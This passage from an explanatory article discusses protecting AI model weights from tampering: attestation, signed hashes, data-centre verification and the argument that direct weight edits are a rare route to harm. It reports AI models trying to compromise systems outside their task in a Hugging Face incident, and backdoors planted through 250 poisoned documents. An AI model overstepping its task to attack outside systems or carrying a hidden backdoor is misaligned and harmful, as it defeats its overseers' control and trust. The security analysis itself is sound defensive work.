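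Some measures against theft, such as giving fewer people access to the weights, would also make tampering harder, but others might not. For example, RAND's third level includes interfaces that make weights difficult to copy. Such an interface can prevent anyone from reading the weights while still allowing an authorised program to replace them.

Banerjee and Aarne say there is no comparable framework for integrity. They want NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary guidance on protecting AI systems throughout development, and they want government teams to test companies' defences by attacking them. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also calls for roadmaps like RAND's and describes the problem as very tractable.

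After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic promised changes to address the failures they had found. OpenAI's plan covers network isolation, monitoring of models' reasoning, alignment training and incident response, but includes no check for unauthorised changes to model weights. Anthropic promised more monitoring of test transcripts and closer scrutiny of its suppliers. These plans respond to particular incidents, so they don't show everything the companies do to protect their weights.

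### Why the tested model has to be the deployed one

The main argument for this monitoring is that it makes safety tests meaningful, because attestation can show that people are using the model that passed. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system already links test results to the model in use.

Checking a hash of the weights would miss changes to a model's prompt and surrounding software, which can greatly affect its behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the prompt and software that customers get instead of a simpler research setup.

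Attestation should therefore also cover the prompt, the surrounding software and any filters. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes extending it across whole data centres, so that a company could prove to outsiders that a particular model is running with particular safeguards. Many of the necessary technologies exist, but they don't yet form a complete system, and regulators can't require one until there are precise standards.

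A company could also use these measurements to find its own models in an emergency. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that all work involving the family of research models behind the attack had stopped. Six days later, they found another version from the same family, which received little traffic, and shut it down. If every accelerator had reported a signed hash of its loaded weights, OpenAI could have searched those reports and found known versions much sooner. Finding versions that someone had trained further would also require records of which model each one came from.

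### A rare route to harm

The main argument against this monitoring is that AI harm seems to rarely come from direct changes to weights. Of the five documented or alleged cases in the table, only the ByteDance case involves an unauthorised change to weights, and the accused intern denies it. Even Banerjee and Aarne, who want companies to take integrity much more seriously, consider most direct edits a lower priority than poisoned training data.

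Research by Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. An attacker who can influence training by publishing documents has less reason to break into a guarded server, and monitoring the server would not stop them.

The same engineers could spend their time on more common problems. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's cybersecurity test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing the impossible tasks, closing the route to the internet and acting on the first alert would all have addressed the Hugging Face incident more directly than checking weights.

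But the number of known cases may understate the risk. Users noticed Grok's altered prompt because its answers were bizarre, whereas a well-made backdoor might produce nothing unusual for months. A company that never compares its running weights with an approved copy is also unlikely to discover that someone has changed them.

The objection is also much weaker for checks that add little overhead. Signing saved weights and hashing them when they load takes seconds or minutes and needs no new chips, so it could be worthwhile even if tampering is rare. Justifying an on-chip detector that slows every computation by 10% would take much better evidence that attackers use this route.
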